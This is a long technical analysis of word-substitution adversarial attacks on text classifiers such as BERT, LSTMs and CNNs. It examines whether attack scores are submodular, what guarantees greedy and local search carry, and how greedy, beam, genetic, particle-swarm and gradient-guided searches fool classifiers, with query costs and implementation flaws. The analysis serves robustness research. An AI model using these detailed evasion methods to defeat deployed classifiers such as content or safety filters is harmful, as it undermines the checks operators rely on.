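Liu and colleagues tested trained classifiers on 100 random inputs from each of three datasets. They used a convolutional network for AG's News, a bidirectional LSTM for the film-review sentences of SST-2, and BERT for IMDB. Only one of the 300 inputs, from SST-2, had a submodular score. They conclude that the score in a word-substitution attack is almost surely not submodular.

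That conclusion is reasonable if taken literally, but the test can't distinguish a score that is nearly submodular from one that is far from it. An input fails if it has a single violation of any size, and even short texts allow many comparisons. A sentence with five replaceable words and three substitutes for each has 10 pairs of positions, 9 pairs of substitutes for each pair of positions, and 64 versions of the other three words. This gives 5,760 comparisons between the effects of making two substitutions separately and together. If each comparison independently had a 99% chance of showing diminishing returns, the chance that all 5,760 did would be less than 1 in 10²⁵.

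A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues' scores are on a probability scale, which can show increasing returns even for a classifier in which the substitutions don't interact. For example, suppose a two-label classifier adds up a fixed amount of evidence from each word. The total is the log-odds of the wrong label, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that label's probability. The log-odds start at −4, and each of two substitutions adds 2.

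| Substitutions made | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds | Probability | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | – | 0.018 | – |
| one | −2 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| both | 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.381 |

On the log-odds scale, this score is linear, so greedy search finds the best text. On the probability scale, the second substitution adds almost four times as much as the first, so the classifier fails the test. The curve that converts log-odds to probabilities gets steeper until the probability reaches 0.5, and an attack on a correctly classified text starts below 0.5. Many of the 299 failures may therefore come from the softmax rather than from interactions between words.

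It also matters how the test scored sets with two substitutes for the same word. If it gave them a score of 0, as Liu and colleagues do when they derive their guarantee, practically every input with a word that had three or more substitutes would have failed automatically. The paper doesn't specify the score. It refers readers to a code repository, *NLP Attack LocalSearch*, for the detailed results, but the repository's front page describes only the folders for comparisons with four other attacks.

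### Two examples from BERT

Liu and colleagues also give a specific counterexample, which is more convincing. It uses a BERT classifier trained on IMDB reviews and takes the probability of the negative label as the score.

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| I love this movie | 0.00002432 |
| I get this movie | 0.00002724 |
| I love this cinema | 0.00002664 |
| I get this cinema | 0.00003141 |

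Replacing "love" with "get" raises the score by 0.00000292 in the original sentence and by 0.00000477 after "cinema" has replaced "movie". The softmax doesn't explain this, because the score isn't submodular in log-odds either: the gain grows from about 0.113 to about 0.165. These figures are changes in the logarithm of the probability, which is almost the same as the log-odds when probabilities are this small.

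The violation occurs far from the point where the label would change. The two substitutions together raise the log-odds of the negative label by 0.256, but it would take an increase of about 10.6 to make that label the more likely one. BERT gives each of the four texts a probability above 99.99% of being positive. One pair of words in a four-word sentence is also too little evidence to tell how common or how large such interactions are in longer reviews.

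*HydraText* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a paper on attacks that also try to keep the changes small, gives another example. The model is BERT trained on single sentences from film reviews, the sentence is "arguably the year's silliest movie", and the score is one minus the probability of the correct label.

| Substitutions | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0041 |
| "silliest" → "weirdest" | 0.0322 |
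| "arguably" → "probably" | 0.0020 |
| both | 0.0044 |

The paper presents this as a violation of submodularity, but it reverses the two gains. "Weirdest" raises the score by 0.0281 in the original sentence and by only 0.0024 once "probably" is in place, so the returns diminish. They also diminish on the log-odds scale, from about 2.09 to 0.79. The example does show that the score isn't monotone, because "probably" halves it, so the 63% and one-half guarantees don't apply.

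### Could transformers be approximately submodular?

Yoo and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the attack problem "may be approximately submodular" for transformers such as BERT. They present this as an idea for future work and note that attacks on image classifiers have used submodularity to save queries. They cite their discussion section as support, but that section doesn't mention submodularity.

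Their results do show that greedy search comes close to beam search, which keeps several promising texts at each step instead of one, but this isn't specific to transformers. On Yelp reviews and single-sentence film reviews, across three search spaces, the success rate of beam search keeping eight texts at each step averaged 3.3 percentage points higher than that of greedy search against BERT, and 1.1 points higher against an LSTM. If a small difference were evidence of submodularity, the evidence would be stronger for the LSTM, though some success rates against it were already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement.

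A small difference between greedy and beam search is weak evidence about submodularity. Beam search also builds its texts one substitution at a time, so it can miss the same combinations as greedy search if the first substitution looks unpromising. Particle swarm optimization, which changes a whole population of texts, succeeded on 47.2% of Yelp reviews against BERT with word-vector substitutes, compared with 42.7% for beam search. Success rates also measure only how often the label changed, not how the gain from one substitution depends on the others.

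Testing whether a text classifier is submodular requires measuring how edits interact, which Liu and colleagues do with the submodularity index. For each group of edits, they add up the gains from making each edit separately and subtract the gain from making them all together. The index is the lowest such difference over all the groups and starting texts considered, so it is never negative for a submodular score. In "I love this movie", the separate gains add up to 0.00000524 and the joint gain is 0.00000709, so the index is at most −0.00000185.

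They calculated the index for BERT on one SST-2 sentence by enumerating every text in its search space, and used it to derive a lower bound for their search method. The index is a minimum, so it reflects only the worst group of edits. It also depends on the scale of the probabilities, so a strong interaction between two words barely affects it if the probabilities are tiny.

A more informative measure would be the sum of the separate gains divided by the joint gain, calculated from log-odds and only for texts that the attack permits. When the joint gain is positive, a submodular score always has a ratio of at least 1. The ratio is 0.80 for "get" and "cinema", and 0 for two edits that only work together.

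Each pair of edits takes four queries, so 10,000 pairs from one input would take 40,000 queries, or 40 seconds for a model that processes a thousand texts per second. Researchers could compare the spread of these ratios for a transformer and an LSTM on the same inputs. The texts that greedy search passes through matter most, because the proof of its guarantee needs diminishing returns only there. If an input is short enough to test every combination of substitutions, researchers could find the best text, take its substitutions for words that greedy search hasn't yet changed, and compare the gains from adding them separately and together. Ratios near or above 1 for BERT would support Yoo and colleagues' suggestion, while ratios near 0 would mean that greedy search can't detect some of the most useful combinations.

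## What can be guaranteed when the score is not submodular?

Researchers have defined several measures of how far a score is from submodular, and proved guarantees that weaken as that distance grows. If the only constraint is a limit on the number of items, the guarantee for greedy search falls smoothly from 63% of the best score towards 0. But when each word can have at most one substitute, greedy search can fall arbitrarily far below the best score even if the submodularity ratio, the best-known of these measures, is close to its ideal value. Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee for local search that doesn't require submodularity, but it gives almost no information about real texts.

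### The submodularity ratio

For "get" and "cinema", the separate gains add up to 0.80 of the joint gain in log-odds. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the lowest value of this fraction as the submodularity ratio, γ. They wanted to explain why greedy search works so well at choosing variables for linear regression. For disjoint sets *S* and *T* with a positive joint gain,

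$$\gamma = \min_{S,\,T} \frac{\sum_{t \in T} \big[f(S \cup \{t\}) - f(S)\big]}{f(S \cup T) - f(S)}.$$

For a monotone score, γ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 only if the score is submodular. Because γ is a minimum, a single pair of edits that raise the score only in combination makes it 0.

The earlier proof of the greedy guarantee needs only a small change. The separate gains from the best set's items now add up to at least γ times the remaining gap, so the best single item closes at least γ/*m* of that gap. After *m* steps, greedy search has reached at least 1 − (1 − γ/*m*)ᵐ of the best score, which is never less than 1 − *e*^(−γ). *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, gives the same proof for choosing attributes. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Ward, 2026) cites a later proof that no polynomial-time algorithm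 can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − *e*^(−γ).

If the score is the probability of the wrong label and starts near 0, this guarantee can ensure a flipped prediction only when γ is above ln 2 (about 0.69), because 1 − *e*^(−γ) is less than one half when γ is smaller.

### Adding curvature

Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, improve the bound by combining γ with curvature, α. They extend α, the largest share of its gain that an item can lose, to scores that aren't submodular. Greedy search then reaches at least

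$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha\gamma}\right)$$

of the best score. They also construct scores for which greedy search does no better.

| Submodularity ratio γ | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 19% | 20% |

Low curvature helps most when γ is high. It can't make up for a low γ, because it only limits how much an early choice reduces later gains. Greedy search may still miss items that add little or nothing until certain other items have been chosen.

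Both bounds require a monotone score and no constraint other than a limit on the number of items. Substitutions can lower the score, as "probably" did in the BERT example, so the score is not always monotone. The rule of one substitute per word adds another constraint, which the bounds don't allow.

### One substitute per word

For submodular scores, this rule lowers the greedy guarantee from 63% to 50%. Feldman and Ward prove that for any γ below 1, even 0.99, greedy has no fixed percentage guarantee. Their counterexample can be read as a text in which one word has two substitutes, *v* and *o*, and every other word has one.

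At the start, *v* gains twice as much as any other substitution, so greedy search takes it first. This rules out *o*, which would have made all the other substitutions more valuable. The total score without *o* levels off however many words the attacker changes, while the score with *o* grows like the logarithm of their number. For γ = 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Words with one substitute | Greedy search's score | Best score | Ratio |
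|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.00 | 3.39 | 59% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 4.96 | 45% |
| 500 | 2.35 | 6.56 | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.44 | 14.16 | 17% |

The ratio falls slowly, so the loss in this example is small for a review of ordinary length. Other scores with the same γ might be worse. A crude guarantee of γ/*m* still holds, because the first substitution alone gains at least that share of the best score. With γ = 0.5 and 100 edits, that share is only 0.5%.

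The submodularity ratio doesn't reflect this problem because it adds up gains over a whole set. The gain from *o* grows as the attacker changes more words, which keeps the sum of separate gains high. Greedy search can't use that gain once it has chosen *v* for that word. Local search, which can replace *v* with *o*, finds the best text in this example.

Greedy search regains a guarantee if there is a limit on how much an item's gain can grow as the search adds others. Feldman and Ward describe a result by Gong and colleagues: if an item's earlier gain is always at least a fraction *r* of its later gain, greedy search reaches at least *r*/(1 + *r*) of the best score. The word-by-word proof for submodular scores still works, except that each of the best text's substitutes may now gain up to 1/*r* times as much as greedy search's choice. In the "I love this movie" example, the gain from "get"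 grows from 0.113 to 0.165 in log-odds, so *r* is at most 0.69 and the guarantee is at most 41% of the best score. In Feldman and Ward's example, *r* approaches 0 as the text gets longer. The hundredth word gains 0.001 without *o* and about 0.01 with it.

Chen and colleagues proved that a randomised greedy algorithm achieves an expected score of at least (1 + 1/γ)⁻² times the optimum under any matroid constraint. This factor is 25% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 0.8 and 11% for γ = 0.5.

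### A guarantee for local search

Liu and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the submodularity index, the lowest value of the sum of substitutions' separate gains minus their joint gain. λ, the index for two substitutions at a time, is 0 for a submodular score and negative otherwise.

Their theorem covers every local optimum *S*, meaning a set of substitutions that no single addition, removal or exchange can improve. Let *C* be the best permitted set and *V* the set of all available substitutes. Then

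$$2f(S) + f(V \setminus S) \;\ge\; f(C) + \xi\lambda,$$

$$\xi = \binom{|S \setminus C|}{2} + \binom{|C \setminus S|}{2} + |V \setminus (S \cup C)|\,|S| + |C \setminus S|\,|S \cap C|.$$

The full theorem uses the larger of ξλ and a second expression, which has a slightly different coefficient and another index term.

If the score is submodular, λ is 0 and the right side is *f*(*C*). The left side contains *f*(*S*) twice and *f*(*V* ∖ *S*) once, so *S* or *V* ∖ *S* must score at least a third of *f*(*C*). This bound is their first corollary. Their algorithm therefore also checks *V* ∖ *S*, the set of all substitutes it didn't choose, if that set is permitted. In the three-word example, local search gets stuck at P with a score of 2. The unused substitutes, A, B and Q, happen to form the best text, so the final check finds it.

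That check rarely helps with real texts. If any word has three or more substitutes, at least two of them are left over, and the attacker can't use both. Liu and colleagues give any set containing two substitutes for the same word a score of 0. The inequality then becomes 2*f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*C*). This is their second corollary, which gives a guarantee of one half.

### How strong is the theorem?

Suppose there are 50 substitutes in all, and *S* and *C* are disjoint sets of five. The coefficient is

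$$\xi = 10 + 10 + 40 \times 5 + 0 = 220.$$

If λ is −0.01, the theorem subtracts 2.2 from a best score that can't exceed 1, so the right side is negative and the inequality holds for any text. The theorem is informative only if λ is above −1/220, or roughly −0.005. For a text with 20 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each, ξ rises to 770 and λ must be above −0.0013.

Even a classifier without interactions between words can fall far short of this. In the earlier example with additive evidence, two substitutions each raised the probability of the wrong label by 0.101, but together raised it by 0.482. This puts λ at −0.28 or lower. With ξ = 220, the theorem would subtract more than 60, although greedy search finds the best text for this classifier.

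Because λ is never positive, the theorem can't guarantee more than half of the best score, which is never enough to flip a two-label prediction. So the bound that Liu and colleagues got for their SST-2 sentence, which is very close to 0.5, doesn't support their conclusion that local search will almost surely find a successful attack.

The zero score for impossible sets causes a more basic problem. Suppose the best text *C* changes a word that has two other substitutes, *x* and *y*. Adding *x*, *y* or both to *C* makes the set impossible, so each of these additions changes the score by −*f*(*C*). The separate changes add up to −2*f*(*C*) and the joint change is −*f*(*C*), so λ is at most −*f*(*C*). Since ξ is at least 1 once the search has changed a word, the right side of the theorem is 0 or less, and the theorem guarantees nothing, however the classifier behaves on real texts.

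The same calculation undermines the second corollary, which assumes a submodular score and a word with at least three substitutes. Submodularity requires −2*f* ≥ −*f* for any text that changes this word, so every such text must score 0. The same argument shows that texts that leave the word unchanged must also score 0, so the corollary applies only to a score that is 0 everywhere.

Liu and colleagues probably calculated λ from permitted texts only, since they could not have obtained a bound near 0.5 for the SST-2 sentence with these impossible sets included. But their proof doesn't support a bound calculated that way, because it uses sets such as *S* ∪ *C*, which usually contain two substitutes for the same word.

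Part of the result still holds for monotone scores, provided that impossible sets get scores that keep the function monotone. For example, each filter of a convolutional network can take its maximum over all the chosen substitutes. If the score is also submodular, a lemma in Liu and colleagues' proof then gives 2*f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*C*), so local search has the same one-half guarantee as greedy search.

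If the score is monotone but not submodular, the lemma also gives a better coefficient than the theorem. For two disjoint sets of five, the bound loses at most 25|λ| instead of 220|λ|. The 40 unused substitutes no longer affect it, because they enter the proof only through *V* ∖ *S*. With λ = −0.01 and a best score of 0.9, local search would reach at least (0.9 − 0.25)/2 = 0.325. This version isn't in the paper, and it still doesn't cover substitutions that lower the score.

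### Measuring the distance from submodularity

Liu and colleagues' calculation for the SST-2 sentence seems to be the only published measurement of any of these quantities on a text classifier. The enumeration it required also found the best text, and an evaluator who has the best text doesn't need a guarantee.

Bian and colleagues define a less demanding version of γ that considers only the sets greedy search passes through, but still compares each of them with every possible set of *m* further items. For 20 words with eight substitutes each and at most five edits, computing this version takes about 1.5 billion queries, or 17.5 days at a thousand texts per second, while trying every text within five edits takes six days.

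Sampling takes less computation, but it can only show that γ is *at most* some value, because a pair of edits that the sample missed might have a lower ratio. A guarantee needs a lower limit. For linear regression, Das and Kempe derive one from the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix, which is easy to compute. On the datasets they tested, the true ratio was considerably higher than eigenvalue-based limits and better predicted the performance of greedy search. No comparable, easily computed lower limit is known for a neural text classifier.

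### Guarantees for attacks on categorical data

Related research derives γ from the smoothness of the classifier. It studies categorical data, in which each feature takes one of a fixed list of values, such as the event types in a security log. Text with a fixed list of substitutes for each word fits this description. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, used weak submodularity to relate a classifier's regularity to how easily an attacker can fool it.

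Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvCat*, give an explicit bound. They reject an earlier requirement of non-negative weights as unrealistic and instead limit the error of the first-order approximation. This error must lie between *c*/2 and *M*/2 times the squared distance between two inputs. When the score rises faster than the approximation predicts, their lower bound on the ratio is

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{g + c\,\zeta/2}{g + M\zeta/2},$$

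where *g* is the length of the relevant part of the gradient and ζ is the number of edits. With *g* = 1, *c* = 0, *M* = 1 and five edits, γ is at least 0.29, which guarantees greedy search 25% of the best score. With *M* = 10, the guarantee is below 4%.

The condition limits how quickly a network's slope can change. Orsini and colleagues argue that most neural networks meet it because they are Lipschitz continuous, but Lipschitz continuity limits only the size of the slope. A ReLU is Lipschitz continuous, yet its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so no finite *M* works for all numeric inputs. If the inputs are restricted to a finite list of texts, some finite *M* always exists as long as the gradients exist at those texts. The assumption then excludes almost no classifier, but it guarantees very little unless *M* is small compared with the gradient. For the filter that detects a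 two-word phrase, both *g* and *c* are 0 at the original text, so the bound on γ is 0.

The theorem also does not fully match their greedy search. The search combines each new feature with every subset of the features already changed, so it can undo earlier changes, but its stated query count is too low to include trying *other* values of those features. It could therefore get stuck with *v* in Feldman and Ward's example, whereas the guarantee of 1 − *e*^(−γ) assumes that only the number of features is limited. Because the search tries every subset, ten steps take 98,128 queries with 20 features and eight values each.

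In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the search with the weaker guarantee produced the stronger attack. They changed up to 10% of the words in short political statements from the LIAR dataset, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per attack. Their randomised search, which evaluates only a sample of features at each step, has a guarantee of (1 + 1/γ)⁻², but it reduced accuracy further than the full greedy search on all six fake-news classifiers. On a convolutional network using BERT's word vectors, for example, it reduced accuracy to 16%, compared with 20% for the full search. The time limit may explain the difference, since the full search needs far more queries per step.

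The attack in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) avoids the exponential search by treating each feature as an arm of a slot machine. It uses gradients to select promising features, then repeatedly changes the one with the best combination of past reward and uncertainty. Bao, Han and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Orsini and colleagues give a similar limit for a version that uses no gradients and needs only 170 queries in the example above.

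Regret in Orsini and colleagues' version compares the search with the best *single* feature, so a small regret doesn't show that the search found a good combination. The standard theory also assumes that each arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution, but changing one word can alter the gain from changing another. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and restart the search every few rounds. They observed that rewards stayed roughly stable between restarts but have not proved that they will.

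## How do greedy, beam, genetic, particle swarm and local search work?

All of these searches start from the original text, substitute words and run the victim model on the results until the label changes or no moves remain. They differ in how many texts they keep at once, how they choose what to try next and whether they can undo a substitution.

The table shows how the number of queries grows for a text with *W* replaceable words and *T* substitutes for each. The growth rate for local search comes from Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Yoo and colleagues. The last column gives the most queries each search could make on a text with 20 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each, if there is no limit on edits and the attack never succeeds.

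| Search | Queries grow as | Most queries for 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking (deletion order) | *WT* | 180 |
| Greedy | *W*²*T* | 1,680 |
| Beam of width *b* = 8 | *bW*²*T* | 12,320 |
| Genetic, *g* = 20 generations of *p* = 60 texts | *gpT* | 9,920 |
| Particle swarm, *g* = 20 rounds of *p* = 60 texts | *gpWT* | about 192,000 |
| Local search | *WT* per step | 160 per step |

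### Greedy and beam search

Greedy search repeats three steps:

1. Run the victim model on every text that makes one more substitution in the current text.
2. Keep the text with the highest score.
3. Stop if its label is wrong or no unchanged word has a substitute left. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The first round takes *WT* queries, the next (*W* − 1)*T*, and so on, which gives the *W*² in the table.

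In Yoo and colleagues' version, step 2 keeps the best new text even if it scores no higher than the current one. In the three-word example, greedy search therefore continues after choosing P, adds A and B without raising the score, and ends with a score of 2 after seven queries. When substitutions can lower the score, the last text may score lower than an earlier one. An evaluator who wants the highest score, and not just a changed label, should record the best text found during the search.

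Beam search keeps the *b* best new texts in step 2 instead of one, and extends all of them in the next round. Greedy search is a beam of width one. A width of two is enough for the three-word example:

| Round | Texts tried, with scores | Texts kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1, B 1, P 2, Q 1.5 | P, Q |
| 2 | A+P 2, B+P 2, A+Q 2.5, B+Q 2.5 | A+Q, B+Q |
| 3 | A+B+Q 3.5 (reached twice) | the label changes |

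This takes ten queries, hardly fewer than the 11 it would take to try every altered text. The saving appears only in longer texts.

The repeated text in round 3 does no harm here, but duplicates can reduce beam search to greedy search, and TextAttack's code doesn't remove them. Suppose the example had a fourth word whose only substitute, R, switches on a new feature worth 1.75, and the label changed only above 5. A beam of width two would first keep P and R. In the next round, the best text would be P+R, with 3.75, and it would appear twice, once extended from P and once from R. The two copies would fill the beam, so the search would be greedy from then on and never get past 3.75. Without duplicates, Q+R, with 3.25, would take the second place, and the search would reach A+B+Q+R, with 5.25.

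### Word importance ranking

Word importance ranking saves queries by deciding the order of the words in advance:

1. Calculate an importance for each word in the original text, and sort the words by it.
2. Take the next word in the order and try each of its substitutes in the current text.
3. Keep the substitute with the highest score.
4. Stop if the label is wrong or no words are left. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

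The substitutions take at most *WT* queries. Yoo and colleagues test five orders, which add different amounts:

| Order | Importance of a word | Extra queries for 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | change in score when a marker for an unknown word replaces it | 20 |
| Deletion | change in score when the attacker deletes it | 20 |
| PWWS | the unknown-token value, weighted and multiplied by the best gain from a substitute | 180 |
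| Gradient | size of the score's gradient for its word vector | one forward and one backward pass |
| Random | none | 0 |

The unknown-token and deletion orders rank words by how much the original word matters, which is a poor guide to how well its substitutes would work. They can also miss words that are redundant with each other. In the earlier review with both "excellent" and "superb", deleting either word alone leaves the filter for praise active, so both get an importance of zero.

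In the three-word example, the original words don't switch anything on, so all three tie and the result depends on how the program breaks the tie. Going from left to right finds the best text in four queries, but only because word 3 comes last. Starting with word 3 still leads to P.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced probability weighted word saliency (PWWS). A word's saliency is the drop in the correct label's probability when an unknown word replaces it. PWWS passes the saliencies through a softmax and multiplies each result by the drop that the word's best substitute causes. After the softmax, a word with a saliency of 0.3 gets only 1.35 times the weight of a word with none, so the order in which PWWS replaces words depends mostly on the substitutes.

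Ren and colleagues choose every substitute once, in the original text, so the choices don't take earlier substitutions into account. In the three-word example, the attack gives word 3 the substitute P whatever the order, and ends at 2. After the ranking, it needs at most one more query per word, for a total of at most 200 queries for 20 words. Yoo and colleagues choose each substitute again when they reach its word, which raises the maximum to 340. TextAttack's code also multiplies the saliency weight by the best new score rather than the gain, which can change the order when the original score is well above zero.

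### Using gradients instead of queries

An attacker with access to the model's internals can estimate the effect of every substitution at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each position in the text by a list with a 1 for the item that is there and a 0 for every other item in the vocabulary. Replacing *a* with *b* at position *i* moves the 1 from one entry to the other, so the estimated change in the loss *J* is

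$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} .$$

The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. One forward pass computes the loss, and one backward pass computes its derivatives for every possible replacement.

Ebrahimi and colleagues combine this estimate with a beam search. They rank a sequence of changes by adding up the estimates for each change, calculated on the text that the earlier changes produced. With a beam of width ten and five changes, this takes at most 50 forward and 50 backward passes. For 20 words with eight substitutes each, the same search would need 5,760 queries if it queried every candidate.

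The three-word example shows why the gradient needs recalculating after each change. Suppose the toy classifier counts how often each feature occurs and caps the count at 1. In the original text, the gradient correctly predicts gains of 1 for A, 1 for B, 2 for P and 1.5 for Q. These predictions add up to 4 for A+B+P and 3.5 for A+B+Q, so an attacker who relied on the first gradient alone would choose A+B+P, which scores only 2. After the attacker uses P, the counts of *a* and *b* are at their caps, so the new gradient predicts no gain from A or B. A beam of width two that recalculates the gradient keeps Q and finds the best text.

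HotFlip was originally an attack on single characters. For words, Ebrahimi and colleagues require a substitute to have a similar word vector and the same part of speech, and they do not replace stop words. Under these rules, one or two changes produced adversarial texts for only 2% of the correctly classified sentences in their test set, 41 texts in total. TextAttack relies less on the gradient, using it only to shortlist a few replacements at each position for the search method to choose from.

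Lei and colleagues use the gradient only to decide *where* to substitute:

1. Calculate the length of the gradient for each word's vector.
2. Select the five words with the longest gradients.
3. Run the victim model on every combination of their substitutes, including the current words.
4. Keep the best text, and repeat until the wrong label's probability reaches a threshold or the edit budget runs out.

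The idea comes from the Gauss–Southwell rule in continuous optimization, which updates the coordinate with the largest gradient and provably converges faster than updating coordinates at random. That proof doesn't apply to word substitutions, because they aren't small changes.

Trying combinations lets the search find substitutions that work only together. In the three-word example, the first round covers all 12 texts and finds the best one. But this works only if the search first picks the right words, which it does using the gradient. For the filter that detects a two-word phrase, the gradient at the original text is zero for both words, so it gives no basis for choosing them.

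With eight substitutes per word, a round of five words can take 9⁵ = 59,049 queries, compared with 720 for greedy search with five edits. Yet Lei and colleagues report that their method took only about a quarter as long as greedy search when it could change 20% of the words. That is plausible only if their filters left very few substitutes for most words. With two substitutes per word, a round takes at most 3⁵ = 243 queries.

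### The genetic algorithm

Genetic algorithms keep a whole population of texts and combine them. The attack by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, is built on a subroutine called Perturb. It picks a random word, favouring words with many near neighbours, and finds up to eight substitutes. A language model keeps the four that fit the context best, and Perturb inserts the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability. The full algorithm is:

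1. Apply Perturb to the original text 60 times to make the first generation.
2. Score every text, and stop if the best one has the wrong label.
3. Copy the best text into the next generation unchanged.
4. Make 59 children. For each one, draw two parents with probabilities proportional to their scores, take each word from either parent at random, and apply Perturb to the result.
5. Go back to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

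Each use of Perturb tests the substitutes of a single word, so the number of queries doesn't depend on the length of the text. When the language model's filter leaves only four substitutes, the maximum is 4,960 queries, half the figure in the table.

In the three-word example, Q can't appear in the first generation, because Perturb always chooses P over Q when no other word has changed. Q can appear in the second generation if a child inherits A and the original third word, and Perturb then picks word 3. Perturb chooses Q in that case because A+Q scores 2.5 and A+P scores 2. One more call that picks word 2 completes the best text.

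Implementations of genetic search differ in how they choose parents and whether they check the constraints after combining them. Under Alzantot and colleagues' rule, a text with a score of 0.02 is twice as likely to become a parent as one with a score of 0.01. TextAttack uses a softmax with a temperature of 0.3, which makes the two almost equally likely. Alzantot and colleagues' program didn't check whether the child, the text made by combining two parents, met the constraints. Yoo and colleagues added that check. If a child fails it, their program tries the combination again up to 20 times, then uses one of the parents if every try fails.

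### Particle swarm optimization

Standard particle swarm optimization moves a set of points, called particles, through a continuous space. It adjusts each particle's velocity towards both the best position that particle has visited and the best position any particle has visited.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, redefine a particle's position and velocity because a text can't move part of the way from "film" to "movie". The position is a text, and the velocity is a list with one number *v* per word. The probability that the particle copies a given word from a better text is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵛ), which is 50% for a velocity of 0 and 73% for a velocity of 1. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) uses the same scheme with substitutes that people associate with the original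 word.

The search runs for up to 20 rounds with 60 particles:

1. Make each particle by substituting one random word in the original text, and give every word a random velocity between −1 and 1.
2. Record the best text that each particle has found and the best text overall. Stop if any current text has the wrong label.
3. Update the velocities.
4. Decide at random whether each particle moves towards its own best text. If it does, copy words from that text with the probabilities that the velocities give.
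5. Do the same with the best text overall.
6. Mutate some particles by substituting another word, and go back to step 2.

In step 3, the new velocity of a word is

$$v' = \omega v + (1-\omega)\,(I_{\text{own}} + I_{\text{all}}),$$

where each *I* is 1 or −1, depending on whether the particle's current word matches the one in its own best text and in the best text overall. The inertia ω falls from 0.8 towards 0.2, so old velocities matter less over time. The chance of moving towards the particle's own best text also falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of moving towards the overall best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore spread out early and gather later.

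The probability of mutation is 1 minus twice the share of changed words, with a minimum of 0. A text with 10% of its words changed mutates 80% of the time, and a text with half of them changed never does. In the three-word example, mutation therefore stops once two words have changed. The search can still reach the best text by copying. For example, if one particle is at B+Q and the best text found so far is A+Q, that particle may copy A and keep B.

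The printed formula oddly makes a particle less likely to copy a word that differs from its own, because it sets *I* to 1 when the words match and to −1 when they differ. With ω = 0.5 and a velocity of 0, a word that differs from both best texts gets a new velocity of −1 and a 27% chance of changing. TextAttack's code reverses the sign and uses 3 in place of 1, which by the same formula gives a 95% chance.

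A user pointed out another reversal on GitHub. TextAttack's main loop passes the better text and the particle's current text to the copying function in the wrong order. The function would then start from the better text and copy words back from the current one, so a 95% chance of copying a word from the better text would become a 95% chance of keeping the current word. Particle swarm results from this version of the library may therefore be weak evidence about the algorithm that Zang and colleagues intended.

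Mutation accounts for the high number of queries in the table. Zang and colleagues describe it as a random substitution, which needs few queries. TextAttack instead tests every substitute for every word, finds the best one for each word, and picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to its gain. That takes up to *WT* queries per particle in each round. LEAP, a later variant in TextAttack, always takes the best substitution when it mutates, and copies only about one word per move.

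### Local search

Liu and colleagues' local search keeps a single text, like greedy search, but considers three kinds of move:

1. Try every *insertion* (substituting an unchanged word), every *deletion* (restoring an original word) and every *exchange* (replacing one substitute with another).
2. Make the move with the highest score if it beats the current score. Otherwise, stop.
3. Go back to step 1.

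At the end, the algorithm also checks the set of all unused substitutes, if that set is permitted.

The search can insert any of *T* substitutes at an unchanged word. At a changed word, it can exchange the substitute for one of the other *T* − 1 or delete it, restoring the original word. Each of the *W* words therefore has *T* moves, and a step takes *WT* queries. This assumes that an exchange stays within one word, as in Liu and colleagues' example of replacing "like" with "favor". Their pseudocode also lets the search restore one word and substitute another in the same move. With five of 20 words changed and eight substitutes per word, that would add 5 × 15 × 8 = 600 queries to a step.

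The search can't return to an earlier text because every move has to raise the score. If the score is a probability and each move must raise it by at least ε, the search makes at most 1/ε moves. A minimum gain of 0.01, for example, allows at most 100 moves, or about 16,000 queries for the 20-word text.

In the three-word example, the search gets stuck at P because no single move raises the score, and only the final check of unused substitutes finds a better result. A version that also accepted moves that leave the score unchanged could add A, exchange P for Q to reach 2.5, and then add B to reach 3.5. It would need a limit on the number of such moves, or it might add and remove A forever.

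### Which mistakes can a search undo?

Greedy search, word importance ranking and beam search can't undo a substitution. But beam search can drop a text that began with a bad substitution, provided that a better text is still in the beam. In the three-word example, a beam of width two keeps Q in the first round because Q has the second-highest score. It would have dropped Q if two other substitutions had scored higher.

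Local search can correct a mistake when a single move fixes it and raises the score. If greedy search picked a substitute that a later substitution made worse than its alternatives, local search swaps it for a better one. Local search fails when the correction takes two moves and the first doesn't raise the score, as with P.

The genetic and swarm searches can make such corrections because they also keep texts with lower scores. A text with P can take the original third word, or Q, from another text in the population. Whether this happens depends on chance, so two runs on the same input can give different answers. Lei and colleagues' search can replace several words at once, and its printed steps don't prevent a later round from selecting a word again.

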